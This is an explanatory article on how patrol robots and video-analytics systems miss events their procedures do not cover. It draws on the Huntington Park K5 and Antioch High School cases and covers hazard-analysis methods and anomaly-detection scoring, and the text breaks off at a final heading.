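# How autonomous security and monitoring systems handle events their procedures do not cover

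## Patrol robots, monitoring systems and the procedures they follow

Autonomous security and monitoring systems watch over a place without a person steering them from minute to minute. Some are robots that drive or walk around a park, an office or a factory. Others are programs that analyse the pictures from fixed cameras. All of them follow a *procedure*, the rules that set what the system does in each situation its owners expect. Some of these rules are programmed into the machine, and others may be written in a binder at a police station. Sooner or later such a system meets an *unlisted event*, for which the procedure gives no instruction or only one written for a different situation. A case from Huntington Park, a city near Los Angeles, shows what can happen.

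### Huntington Park, 2019

According to *What the Watchbot Sees*, Huntington Park agreed in November 2018 to pay $240,000 for a three-year lease of a K5, a three-wheeled patrol robot from the Silicon Valley company Knightscope. The police department put it to work in June 2019 in Salt Lake Park, a 23-acre site with sports grounds and a recreation centre. The robot, nicknamed HP RoboCop, had the word POLICE in large letters on its body and an emergency alert button. MuckRock's *Huntington Park's new “RoboCop” stores pedestrians' faces, scans license plates* includes the report in which the police asked the council to approve the purchase. The report says the K5 can "differentiate between a harmless passer-by and potential criminal".

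On 4 October that year, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 77*, a fight broke out in the park's parking lot. A bystander, Cogo Guebara, went to the robot and pressed the button. "It just kept ringing and ringing, and I kept pushing and pushing," she told NBC News, as quoted by IFLScience. The robot said "step out of the way", then continued along its programmed path, occasionally playing a message about keeping the park clean. Another witness, Rudy Espericuta, called the police on his phone. Gizmodo's *Useless Police Robot Fails to Call For Help When Needed* reports that fifteen minutes later a woman from the fight left on a stretcher with a bleeding cut on her head.

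The police chief, Cosme Lozano, said the button did not connect to his department. Calls went to Knightscope, and would continue to until the police had developed protocols for handling them, as Futurism's *The robot told the woman calling for help* reports. The robot filmed around the clock, but its video also went to Knightscope, and according to Gizmodo the department could not open the feed. autoevolution reports that the robot was not yet fully operational, according to Lozano, and that the police had not disclosed this when they introduced it. As recently as August, Rodela (2019) had told police readers in *The HP Robocop Reports for Duty* that the robot could send live footage to the department. Visitors to the park had no way to know which description was right. One visitor, Violete Alvaraz, asked NBC's reporter whether she should still call 911.

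The manufacturer gave a somewhat different account a week later. Knightscope's *Does It Work?* (2019) describes the button as part of the Intercom, an optional feature that the city had not yet started using. The Intercom lets a person near the robot talk with someone at the client's monitoring or dispatch centre. Knightscope wrote that after the incident it helped the city activate the Intercom, set it to dial a dispatch landline and tested it. It also held more training, discussed new operating procedures, and promised that future clients would get contingency plans for any feature they left unused.

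Lozano's and Knightscope's accounts do not quite fit together. Lozano said the calls went to the manufacturer, while Knightscope said nobody had set up the feature. Knightscope also wrote that clients monitor all the robot's security functions through a browser page that comes with it, which is hard to reconcile with the police department being unable to see the video. The press reports don't help settle this because they all draw on the same NBC News story. Neither side disputes that for about four months, the button on a robot with POLICE on its side did not reach the police. As far as Knightscope described it, the repair required a phone number, a test and some agreement about who does what.

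By February 2020 the button did reach police dispatchers, according to Knightscope's *What Happened in Huntington Park?* (2020). The same post reprints an analysis that the police submitted to the city council. The department logged 277 entries of police activity in the park between June and December 2018, before the robot arrived, and 249 in the same months of 2019. Crime or incident reports fell from 48 to 26, and arrests rose from 11 to 14. The police wrote that the robot was "operating at full capacity" in the second period, which includes the October day of the fight, and they read the lower total as a sign of success. But the total included requests for help through the alert button, and a press that went to Knightscope, or to nobody, would leave no entry in a police log. An unconnected button would therefore, if anything, have lowered the total.

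Huntington Park voted 5–0 to renew the contract for two years (City of Huntington Park, 2021), and Knightscope announced a sixth year in 2024. Many such programmes elsewhere have ended, including at least 13 of the 21 that 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting* counts since 2015.

### The parts of a system

Five parts usually connect an event to a person who can deal with it, and Huntington Park had trouble with the last one.

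The AI Incident Database lists the K5's sensors as video cameras, microphones, lidar (which measures distance with laser light), sonar, and detectors for heat, vibration and radio signals from devices. Security Management's *AI Robot on Patrol* describes an office robot from another company, Cobalt Robotics, with more than 60 sensors, at the Kansas City office of Kenton Brothers, a security firm.

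The sensor data then goes to detectors, programs that each search it for one thing on a list. The Cobalt robot's list includes smoke, hazardous spills, and open doors and windows. The K5's detectors pick out faces, licence plates and smartphones, which software can compare with a "blacklist". Quartz quotes Knightscope's promise to buyers that a match triggers an alert. A blacklist is itself a simple procedure, and it can also have gaps. MuckRock found nothing in the city's documents on how the police decide whom to put on it.

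Other detectors report anomalies by comparing what they observe with a record or statistical model of what is usual. An *anomaly* is an observation that departs from what is normal for that place, time and task, whether or not it is dangerous. Anomalies overlap with events that procedures do not list, but the two are not the same. A burglar in an office at three in the morning is an anomaly, but security procedures cover burglary. If fights break out outside a bar every Saturday, a statistical model may classify them as normal even though the procedure does not cover them.

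A patrol robot's route or schedule determines where its sensors are at a given time. The K5 in Salt Lake Park could drive only on cement walkways, and Gizmodo reports that it could not monitor anything beyond the north end. A fixed camera's coverage depends on its field of view and the hours when someone switches the analysis on.

The response rules specify what the system does when a particular detector fires at a given place and time, such as play a message, save the clip, stop, or send an alert. They should also include a *fallback action*, the default when the system cannot continue normally, such as stopping and waiting. The Cobalt robot, for example, stops when a person steps in front of it. A fallback action starts only when the system detects that something has gone wrong. In Huntington Park, the K5 drove on because its path was clear, and nothing in the accounts suggests that it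 detected a problem.

The last part is the link to an *operator*, the person, usually remote, who supervises the system and receives its escalations. An *escalation* passes a situation from the system to a person who can decide or act. A call to someone who can do neither leaves the situation unresolved. With the Cobalt robot, a specialist at the manufacturer reviews each alert, works out what to do and decides whether to involve the police. When Kenton Brothers hired a new cleaning crew, the robot alerted this specialist to unfamiliar people in the building. Probably nobody had written a rule about new cleaners, but the system didn't need one because it had a general detector for unfamiliar people and a specialist who could find out who they were. This account comes from a source favorable to the robot, a Kenton Brothers vice-president who also wrote that his staff love it. He did not say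 how many alerts of this kind the specialist received or how many were useful.

The same five parts turn up in three families of system, with different weak points.

Mobile patrol robots include the K5, the Cobalt robot and the three Daxbots that Salem, Oregon, tried out in a downtown parking garage. 404 Media reports that the Daxbots recorded licence plates, photographed vehicles that broke the garage's rules and shared data with the police. A patrol robot can carry its sensors to where they are useful, but it can be in only one place at a time. People also walk up to it and expect things of it, so the public is in effect an untrained sixth part of the system.

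Fixed-camera analytics software processes video from stationary cameras. Its procedures typically list events such as a person crossing a line drawn on the image, someone lingering too long, or a bag left behind by its owner. The unchanging view makes it easier to learn what is normal. But a fixed camera cannot move to see behind a parked van, and most have no button for a bystander to press.

Industrial inspection robots follow a set route through a plant. At each stop they read a gauge, take a thermal image or record the sound of a motor, and the software compares the result with limits an engineer has set. The events their procedures list concern equipment far more than people, so the gaps are different too. In an invented example, the procedure requires a pump's pressure to be between 3 and 5 bar. The robot reads 4.1 bar, correctly logs a pass and moves on without recording that a ladder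 two metres away is leaning against the handle of the emergency shut-off valve.

### Four ways to lose an unlisted event

Information about an event that no procedure mentions can be lost at several points before it reaches a person. It is useful to distinguish four of these points, because a remedy for one often does not fix the others.

1. The system does not sense the event. A fight at the far end of Salt Lake Park, away from the walkways the K5 could use, might have left no trace in its data. Better software would not help here. Only another sensor, a different route or a person's report would.
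2. The system senses the event but does not recognise it. A camera films a man collapsing while the program searches the same frames for licence plates, and somebody finds the clip the next day. Learned detectors can fail in this way even on events they ought to catch. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, told 404 Media that AI decision systems can perform "miserably" once a situation falls outside their training data.
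3. The system recognises the event, but no rule applies. The software labels the scene correctly as a person lying on the ground, but the response rules deal only with trespassers and vehicles. The label goes into a log. Or else the nearest rule fires, and the robot plays the closing-time announcement to an unconscious man.
4. The system reports the event and nobody acts. The phone rings in an empty office, or the alert is one of several hundred that night, or the person who picks up has no authority to send anyone.

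An event has to get past all four points before anyone acts on it, so small losses add up. Suppose, as an invented example, that 90% of unlisted events get past each point and that the losses are independent. Someone then acts on 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.656 of the events, so about a third are lost even though each point loses only 10% of those that reach it. If nobody answers the phone, the last factor is zero, and no event leads to action however good the cameras are.

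The Huntington Park case belongs mainly under the fourth heading. Guebara saw and recognised the event herself and reported it with the robot's button for calling help, but as far as anyone has said, nobody acted on the report where it was received. A call for help was a listed event in Knightscope's design but not in the city's procedure, because the police had yet to write that part. A procedure shared by two organisations can look complete to each of them even when the step connecting their parts is missing.

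The incident may also involve the third kind of loss. "Step out of the way" sounds like the programmed response to a person blocking the robot's path. If so, the K5 responded to Guebara with a rule written for a different situation. This is an inference from the wording, and no account confirms it.

Nobody reported whether Knightscope received the calls or had a person on duty to answer them. It is also unclear whether the robot's cameras had the fight in view, and whether the K5 had any detector that could have recognised a fight. Whether a working button would have spared the injured woman any harm is unknown too, as she may already have been cut when Guebara first pressed it. In the AI Incident Database, annotators classified the case under a scheme called CSETv0, which distinguishes three types of failure (the design did not suit its purpose, the system could not cope with its surroundings,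 or people could not monitor or control it). They marked the case "unknown/unclear". A second, automatic classification on the same page attributes the failure to a lack of capability or robustness. That seems wrong, or at least unproven, because the repair consisted largely of connecting a phone line.

The K5's behaviour that day also illustrates the main trade-off in designing these systems. It kept to its route, asked a person to move and played its messages, all as programmed. Strict compliance is predictable, and people can check it before and after the fact, but it fails in an event that the programmed rules do not cover. A system with some room for judgement might do better. For instance, a vision-language model, an AI model that takes images and text and answers in text, could describe the scene in the parking lot and choose a response that no rule mentions. But nobody could be sure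 beforehand what the system would do, and its good behaviour in a hundred test scenes is weaker evidence about the next one than a written rule would be.

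## Finding what the procedure and the sensors leave uncovered

It helps to know how many events the existing rules and sensors do not cover before choosing between strict rules and machine judgement. Much of this work needs only paper, a floor plan and a few people who know the site. It starts with the sensors, where an event can first be missed.

### Antioch High School, 2025

On 22 January 2025, Solomon Henderson, a 17-year-old student, opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. He killed 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante and wounded others before shooting himself. The school had software from Omnilert, a Virginia company, that searches video from ordinary security cameras for visible guns. The software gave no alert for Henderson's pistol, but it did give alerts when police officers arrived with their weapons out. Nine months later, the same product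 mistook a bag of crisps for a gun at Kenwood High School in Maryland (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*).

The day after the shooting, Sean Braisted, a spokesperson for Metro Nashville Public Schools, said the system had failed because Henderson was too far from the cameras, according to Axios' *Nashville reels after shooting at Antioch High School*. Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, told Gizmodo that the gun was not visible and that the software had not failed to recognise it (*School's AI Gun Detector Failed to Detect Gun in Nashville School Shooting*). Omnilert later told WPLN News that the district or the school had put the software on about a quarter of the cameras, and that the only one of these in the cafeteria pointed at a different part of the room. The company also believed that Henderson had kept the pistol hidden until he reached the cafeteria and began shooting.

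A gun that is too far from the camera and a gun that is out of view call for different fixes. A hypothetical camera with an image 1,920 pixels wide and a 90-degree view covers a strip twice as wide as its distance from the subject. At 5 metres the strip is 10 metres wide, which gives 192 pixels per metre, so a 20-centimetre pistol takes up about 38 pixels. At 20 metres the strip is 40 metres wide and the same pistol takes up about 10 pixels, perhaps too few for the software to tell it from a phone. If the gun was too far away, as the district says, a sharper or closer camera might have detected it, but if it was out of view, as Omnilert says, a sharper image would not have helped and someone needed to turn the camera or add another one.

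The alerts on police weapons show that the connection from the cafeteria camera to an alert worked that day. Omnilert treats them as proof that the system was fully functional, but they are much weaker evidence about whether the software would have detected one pistol, held by a student at another distance and angle, in the seconds before he fired.

Antonyous Henin, a survivor whom Henderson shot in the arm, offered a third explanation when he sued Omnilert and the installer, System Integrations, on 1 May 2026. According to Security Business' *Legal Brief* (2026), he alleges that Omnilert knew, or should have known, that detection depended on camera placement, lighting, distance and visibility, and that it failed to warn the schools that bought the product. He also accuses the installer of negligently positioning and configuring the cameras. His complaint quotes Omnilert's marketing, which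 promised detection "before a shot is fired". WPLN News reported that Omnilert had yet to answer the suit in court, and Security Business still described the case as pending in its September 2026 issue. So no court has tested any of the three explanations, which could all be partly true. Escalante's parents have separately sued the district and the city government, and Nashville Scene reports that their suit also cites the detection failure.

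A sensing map drawn up beforehand would have made most of this argument unnecessary. For each space on the floor plan, and each event that matters there, it records:

- which sensor should pick the event up, and from what distance
- what blocks the view, and whether the light is good enough at all hours
- whether the analysis software runs on that camera at all
- how long the event is visible before the harm is done

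Musa's *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school* reports that Fraser told CNN the software detects a visible gun in under a second and in most cases starts an emergency response in under 20 seconds. In the same article, Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union points out that most attackers take the weapon out very shortly before they use it. If a gun comes out five seconds before the first shot, a response that takes 20 seconds to start begins 15 seconds after that shot, even if the camera has a perfect view. Since the shooting, the district has added Omnilert to more cameras and put scanners from another company, Evolv, in its middle and high schools. Scanners at the door at least address concealed guns, which more cameras do not.

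### Two K5 accidents

A robot's sensors can also work while its map or rules omit a hazard. On 7 July 2016, a K5 at the Stanford Shopping Center in Palo Alto, California, collided with a 16-month-old boy, Harwin Cheng, who ended up on the ground with a scraped leg and some swelling. His family and the manufacturer, Knightscope, agree on this but not on how it happened. *K5 Security Robot Runs Over Toddler at California Mall* (Crowe, 2016) reports his mother, Tiffany Teng, as saying that the 300-pound robot hit his head, knocked him face down, kept moving and ran over his right foot. Knightscope (2016) wrote that the robot veered left to avoid him, that he ran backwards into its front, and that it then stopped. It also wrote that the sensors registered no vibration alert and that the motors did not fault as they would on meeting an obstacle. The Stanford Daily's *Knightscope issues report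 on robot incident at Stanford Mall* (2016) describes this as an admission that the sensors had not registered an obstacle correctly, which goes further than the company's statement. But even on Knightscope's account, a toddler ran into the robot without triggering a vibration alert or a motor fault, so a rule that relied on those signals would not have applied. Knightscope also cited 25,000 miles of driving without a reported incident, but did not say how many of those miles involved toddlers running near the robot. The parents said a security guard had told them that another child was hurt days earlier, which nobody has confirmed.

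On 17 July 2017, a K5 left its route at Washington Harbour, an office and retail complex in Washington, D.C., and tumbled down some steps into a fountain. Bisnow's *Suicide Robot* reports that it was the robot's first day without the Knightscope engineers who had taken it round the complex to map its route. The property manager checked the outdoor cameras and found that nobody had pushed it. Unlike these facts, the explanation for the fall comes from the manufacturer. Knightscope concluded from the robot's data recorder, video and several days of tests on site that a wheel had skidded on loose brick and that the software for detecting wheel slip had missed the skid. It said this made the cliff detection, which should keep the robot away from drops, "not suitable for that instance". The company did not explain how the missed skid affected the cliff detection. The robot may have estimated its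 position partly from its wheel rotation and so misjudged where the steps were. If Knightscope is right, the engineers' mapping did not capture how the ground would affect the robot's wheels.

### System-theoretic process analysis

According to Knightscope, no part broke in either accident, so a search for parts that might break would probably have missed both. *System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) is a method for finding accidents of this kind in advance. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, describe an example from Washington state's car ferries. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When the ferries sailed, the parked rental cars moved with them, and the devices, working as designed, disabled every one. The ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

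The method has four steps.

1. Name the losses and the hazards. A loss is anything the people concerned refuse to accept, such as an injury or leaked footage. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst surrounding conditions. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping to about seven to ten hazards and leaving single components out of them. "A person needs urgent help and nobody who can give it knows" is a hazard, while "the microphone is broken" is only one possible cause. Turning a hazard round gives a constraint, a condition that the system has to keep to.
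2. Draw the control structure, which means who or what gives commands to whom and what information comes back. Every controller, human or software, has rules for deciding and a *process model*, its current beliefs about the situation. Sometimes the drawing alone exposes a fault. One that Leveson and Thomas mention is feedback that goes to someone with no ability to do anything about it. The Huntington Park video, which went to Knightscope while the police could not open it, looks like a case of this.
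3. List the unsafe control actions. For every command the analysts ask when it would cause a hazard if the controller withheld it, gave it, gave it too early or too late, or stopped it too soon or kept it up too long. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) also counts actions with the wrong content, such as an alert that names the wrong floor. No command is unsafe in itself, only in some context, as *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) stresses. Each entry therefore needs a controller, a type, an action and a context, the four parts given in training slides that IPA, a Japanese government agency, hosts. "The robot continues its patrol while someone is pressing the alert button" has all four.
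4. Work out how each unsafe action could come about. The controller may give the wrong command, or it may give the right one and nobody carries it out. Thomas (2025), in *Developing STPA Scenarios*, lists causes such as an incomplete process model, late or missing feedback, and a disturbance nobody had identified. The skid at Washington Harbour would fit the last of these, and it left the robot with a wrong process model as well.

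Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the accident scenarios the others found and many more, at lower cost. The claim deserves some caution because they developed the method and refer readers to workshop presentations for the details. The third step is also limited because, although the four types are a fairly complete list of the ways a command can go wrong, nobody has a complete list of contexts. An analyst who has never thought of ferries will not write down "the car moves with the engine off because it is on a boat". The method does at least make someone ask, for each command, what else could be happening when the robot gives it.

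### Known and unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, starts from situations, whereas STPA starts from commands. It deals with harm from a vehicle that works as built but whose design or sensors are not good enough for the situation, for example when low sun dazzles a camera. The standard calls the weakness a *functional insufficiency* and the circumstance that exposes it a *triggering condition*. It does not apply to the owner of a patrol robot, but the owner can use its division of scenarios into four classes without much trouble.

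| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A visitor stands in the robot's way, and it stops | The ramp ices over in winter, and the robot cannot brake on it |
| **Unknown** | Something odd that nobody foresaw and that the robot happens to handle well | Loose brick under a K5's wheel, before July 2017 |

Developers generally start by describing what the system should do and in what conditions, and listing the hazards. They then search for insufficiencies and triggering conditions, and add the scenarios they find to the known and hazardous class. Next they change the design, or restrict where and when the system runs, until the remaining risk is acceptable, and test the result against the known scenarios. After that they look for unlisted scenarios by running the system for long periods in varied conditions or by combining conditions at random. They continue this search after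 release because users and surroundings change. Ideally, each unknown hazardous scenario becomes known and is then made harmless.

Knightscope's report on the fountain describes one such move, in which the company added a skid detector to its plans after the fall. The report also argues that a company can develop this technology only in real-world environments. That may well be true, but it means that customers and passers-by are present while the company discovers unknown hazards. One party may also know of a hazard when another does not. Henin's complaint amounts to saying that Omnilert knew the limits of gun detection and the school didn't.

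A log of surprises gives some idea of how many unknown scenarios remain, though nobody can count them directly. The Good–Turing estimate, a statistical formula, divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations to estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. Suppose, with invented figures, that staff log 60 surprising situations during a trial and 12 of the kinds appear only once. The chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind is then about 12/60, or 20%. The estimate assumes that surprises arrive independently and that the site stays the same, so results from a trial in July don't cover surprises caused by ice. It also doesn't show whether the next new kind will be harmless or put a person in danger.

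### Symptom-based procedures in nuclear plants

If some scenarios will always be missing from the list, rules that do not depend on the list would help. Nuclear regulators faced this problem after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. A gauge on the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling circuit, showed plenty of water, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling, and much of the core melted.

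Emergency procedures at the time were *event-based*. Operators first had to diagnose what had happened, such as a broken pipe or a leaking steam generator tube, and then follow the procedure for that event. If they misdiagnosed the event, they followed the wrong procedure, and if two failures happened at once, there might be no procedure to follow. The number of combinations also grows quickly. Ten possible failures form 45 pairs, so covering each failure alone and each pair would take 55 procedures.

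In NUREG-0737, issued in 1980 after the Three Mile Island accident, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required plant owners to reanalyse accidents and improve their emergency procedures. In a 1982 supplement, the NRC asked for procedures organised by safety function, so that operators could handle a wide range of events, including multiple failures and their own mistakes, without diagnosing the event first. NUREG-0899, from the same year, gives guidelines for writing these procedures.

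Such *symptom-based* procedures start from measured conditions. At plants designed by Westinghouse, for example, the operators watch six functions: stopping the chain reaction, cooling the core, carrying heat away, keeping the cooling circuit intact, keeping the containment building intact, and keeping enough water in the circuit. For each function, a short series of readings leads to a colour that sets how urgently they must act. If the core is too hot, they work to get water into it, whether the cause is a stuck valve, a broken pipe or something nobody has thought of. This works because many causes lead to the same few dangerous conditions, and the first response to each condition is largely the same whatever caused it. The Westinghouse procedures also include event-specific sections for when the crew knows what happened.

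Acting on measured conditions fails when the measurements are misleading or unavailable. Operators at Three Mile Island relied on the water level in the pressuriser, which was a poor sign of how much water was in the core. NUREG-0737 therefore also required instruments that showed more directly whether the core was getting enough cooling. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, the tsunami knocked out even the battery power at two reactors, and operators lost most of their instruments there. That July, an NRC task force recommended that plants integrate their emergency procedures with their guidelines for severe accidents.

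In a 1994 study for the NRC, Roth, Mumaw and Lewis examined crews in simulated emergencies and found that operators using symptom-based procedures still had to work out for themselves what was wrong, because the procedures did not fully fit every situation. A reactor is in some ways easier to monitor than a shopping centre, because engineers agree on its handful of critical functions and have instruments for each. There is no agreed list for a shopping centre, and a burglar can deliberately avoid producing a symptom.

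### A parking-garage procedure

The following example is invented. A robot patrols a four-level parking garage at night and sends alerts to a remote operator. Its procedure has six rules:

1. Drive round all four levels once an hour from 20:00 to 06:00.
2. If a person or vehicle blocks the way, stop, ask them to move, and continue when the way is clear.
3. If anyone is in the garage after it closes at midnight, play the closing announcement. If the person is still there after five minutes, alert the operator.
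4. If a car is standing in a fire lane, photograph and log its number plate.
5. If the smoke detector fires, stop and alert the operator.
6. If the battery falls below 20%, return to the charger.

The analysts settle on three hazards: a person needs urgent help and nobody who can help knows; the robot strikes people or vehicles, or blocks their way out; and fire, fumes or water spread and nobody who can act knows. They already find a gap when they draw the control structure. The robot gets nothing back from the operator after an alert, so it has no information about whether anyone has received it.

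Next they take four of the robot's commands through the third step of STPA.

| Command | Withheld | Given | Mistimed | Stopped too soon or kept up too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert the operator | A man lies beside his car at 21:00, and rule 3 starts at midnight | The cleaner sets off rule 3 every night, and the operator stops looking | A woman collapses at 01:00, and the alert waits five minutes | The alert closes when the robot drives on, but the person is still there |
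| Stop | The robot drives into floodwater, which does not count as an obstacle | Smoke stops the robot on the only ramp out | The robot stops on the ramp when a car is already coming down | The robot is still blocking the stairs when the fire crew arrives |
| Play the announcement | A driver asleep in a car hears nothing and gets locked in | The robot draws attention to someone hiding from an attacker | The announcement comes after the gates have locked | None found |
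| Return to the charger | The battery runs flat in front of a fire exit | The robot leaves an injured person at 19% battery | The robot sets off too late to climb from the lowest level | None found |

Sixteen questions about a six-rule procedure reveal 14 gaps. Some are far-fetched, and the owners may decide to leave them uncovered, but the man beside his car at 21:00 is a realistic case.

For the fourth step, the analysts ask why the operator would not be told about the man. The obvious cause is that no rule applies before midnight. The sensing map shows another, which is that the robot sees him too briefly. At 1 metre per second, with a useful camera range of 15 metres, it has him in view for about 15 seconds and does not return for an hour. That is hardly long enough to tell someone unconscious from someone looking for a dropped key. Changing the hours of rule 3 would therefore not be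 enough, because the robot also needs to stop and watch. Even if it sends an alert, the operator may be away from the desk, and rewording rule 3 cannot fix that.

The analysts then rewrite two of the rules by symptom:

- New rule 3: At any hour, stop three metres from anyone who is lying down, motionless or calling out. If this lasts 30 seconds, send the operator the level and bay number, and repeat until the operator confirms. Stay until the operator releases the robot, even if the battery is low. (The closing announcement remains for people who are up and moving.)
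- New rule 5: If visibility falls below 10 metres, the air is 15 °C warmer than usual for that level, or there is standing water ahead, go no further. Back away to a spot clear of ramps and exits, and alert the operator.

Neither rule requires the robot to work out a cause. The new rule 3 applies equally to a heart attack, an overdose, a fall and an assault. It will also stop the robot beside a man repairing his exhaust pipe, so the operator will get some useless alerts. The new rule 5 covers steam and dust as well as smoke, but the robot can follow it only if it has a thermometer and a way to detect water.

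To check the new rules, the analysts list eight events that the old procedure did not handle properly: a driver who collapses at 21:00, a cyclist who falls on the ramp, a burst pipe, a discharged fire extinguisher, a smoking car battery, an overdose in the stairwell, a man trying car doors, and a toddler alone in a locked car. On paper, the new rules handle the first five. This result does not estimate performance, because the same people came up with the events and the rules, and staging events in the real garage might well change it. The stairwell needs its own sensor because the robot cannot climb stairs. The man and the toddler are within the robot's view, but neither produces a reading outside any limit, and the robot drives past people standing next to cars and children sitting in them.

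## Detecting departures from the normal and setting the alarm threshold

The rewritten garage rules still rely on people to choose what the robot measures and where to set each limit. Anomaly detectors do not need a list of measurements and limits, because they compare what they observe with what is usual. They can flag events that nobody thought of, along with many that do not matter.

### Listed events and learned normality

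Developers train a detector for listed events on labelled examples, such as pictures of blocked and clear fire exits, until it can tell the two apart. *Harness Robotic OS* (2026) describes a four-legged patrol robot that uses a vision-language model to help it look for listed hazards. The robot found 95% of overflowing bins and obstructed fire passages, 88% of standing water and 85% of damaged public facilities. The paper also gives an overall miss rate below 5%, which doesn't fit these figures unless it counts misses differently. The results don't measure how well the robot detects events that are not on its list, such as a man lying beside his car.

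The other type of detector learns from normal observations only. Owners can easily record a few weeks of quiet nights, but they can't collect pictures of events they have not imagined. The drawback is that an alert gives a score without identifying the event, so the operator has to work out what is odd about the picture. Marking the odd part would help, but researchers rarely check whether the software does this correctly. In *Is Video Anomaly Detection Misframed?*, Mumcu, Jones and colleagues (2026) found that only five of the 46 papers on the subject at five major conferences in 2024 and 2025 measured whether the detector pointed to the right place in the image.

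*World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) presents a monitor for a gauge-reading Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics. The monitor separates known failures, such as systematic misreadings, from conditions unlike anything in its training data. Examples of known anomalies can improve a detector that otherwise learns only from normal data. In *An Outlier Exposure Approach to Improve Visual Anomaly Detection Performance*, Mantegazza, Giusti and colleagues (2022) found that training their detector with even a few anomalous frames significantly improved its performance on an indoor patrol dataset.

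### From a picture to an alert

A simple detector of departures works in four steps.

1. Record normal observations. For a garage camera, these could be frames from several ordinary weeks.
2. Turn each frame into a list of numbers. A neural network that has already learned from millions of other pictures usually does this, and it gives similar lists for pictures with similar content.
3. Turn each new frame into numbers in the same way, and measure how far it lies from the most similar stored frames. This distance is the anomaly score.
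4. Give an alert if the score is above a threshold.

Rashidi (2026), in *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, uses the five most similar stored frames, the *nearest neighbours*, and calculates

score = 1 − (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅) / 5

where each s is the cosine similarity between the new frame and one neighbour. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. Suppose, with invented figures, that a frame of an empty parking bay has similarities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.95. Their mean is 0.966, so the score is 0.034. A frame with thick smoke has 0.81, 0.80, 0.79, 0.78 and 0.77, with a mean of 0.79 and a score of 0.21. A threshold of 0.10 separates them.

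*Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025) uses only the nearest neighbour, for a robot arm that may find something in front of the door handle it is reaching for. With one neighbour, a single odd picture among the stored frames is enough to make similar pictures look normal. Averaging over five neighbours makes this less likely.

Step 2 can lose small objects. Rashidi's networks take 224-pixel images as input, so the pistol in the earlier example, which spanned 38 pixels of a 1,920-pixel image, would shrink to about 4 pixels and hardly change the score for the whole frame.

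A second common score is the *reconstruction error*. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the picture from it. If it has been trained only on normal pictures, it should rebuild those well and others badly. The error is the average squared difference between the original pixels and the rebuilt ones. For example, an invented picture with four pixels of brightness 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 might be rebuilt as 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6. One pixel is off by 0.1, so the error is 0.01 / 4 = 0.0025. An unfamiliar picture of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 might come back as 0.4, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4, with an error of (0.25 + 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.09) / 4 = 0.1475. Mantegazza, Redondo and colleagues (2021), in *Sensing Anomalies as Potential Hazards*, studied this approach on more than 200,000 frames from robots, with the idea that a robot could avoid whatever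 produced a high score. Autoencoders sometimes rebuild abnormal pictures well too, which gives the anomaly a low score.

The threshold is usually set from the scores of normal runs. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses the 95th percentile of those scores, taken from 50 normal runs for each simulated task and 10 for the real one. About one normal run in twenty will then set off a false alarm. If the garage robot gave one score to each of its ten hourly rounds a night, it would raise a false alarm every other night on average, which an operator could tolerate. If it scored every frame, the same 5% rate would produce far more false alarms than an operator could tolerate.

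### Point, contextual and collective anomalies

Researchers usually divide anomalies into three kinds, a classification that *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) credits to Chandola and colleagues (2009), among others.

A *point anomaly* is a single observation that is unusual by itself. For example, a fire in the garage is unusual at any hour and on any level. The nearest-neighbour method detects this kind of anomaly most easily because no stored frame looks like it.

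A *contextual anomaly* is unusual only in its setting, like a delivery van that would be ordinary on the ground floor at three in the afternoon but is there at three in the morning. *A Typology of Data Anomalies* (2021) points out that the analyst must specify the context, such as a place or a period, before running the analysis. A detector that compares the van with stored frames from all hours will find many vans and give it a low anomaly score. Position within the picture can also matter. Mumcu and colleagues describe a scene where people walk on the grass in one area but never in another, so knowing that someone is on grass doesn't show whether that is unusual. None of the 46 papers they surveyed presented a model that depends on location in this way.

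A *collective anomaly* is a group of observations that are unusual together, although each may look normal alone. For example, a man tries the handle of a different stairwell door each night for two weeks, leaving after each attempt. Any single visit looks like a tenant who forgot his key. *Anomaly Detection in Univariate Time-series* (2020) gives the example of a bank customer who withdraws $500 every day for a week, and notes that some methods for detecting point anomalies miss contextual and collective anomalies entirely.

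Changing what the system counts can turn a collective anomaly into a point anomaly. If a garage normally has zero to three failed attempts to open a stairwell door each week, a week with twelve stands out. But someone has to think of counting those attempts first, so a learned detector still partly depends on a list of what to watch for.

### Rare events and dangerous events

An anomaly score measures how unusual something is, which is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. The drone in *A real-time UAS hyperspectral anomaly detection system* (2026) looked for objects whose reflected light differed from that of their surroundings. It found an inflatable tank placed for the test, but it also flagged traffic cones, mismatched path tiles, drainage grates and stretches of road, even though the researchers had chosen the threshold by eye to keep false positives low. Rashidi, who writes that "rarity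 is not threat", used datasets whose official anomalies include bicycles on a walkway and people running.

Missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. If Omnilert is right about Antioch High School, Solomon Henderson looked like any other student until he began shooting, and a better model of what is normal would not have flagged him earlier. The toddler in the locked car is a similar case, though monitors that use language models to interpret scenes might help in that case.

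### The base rate

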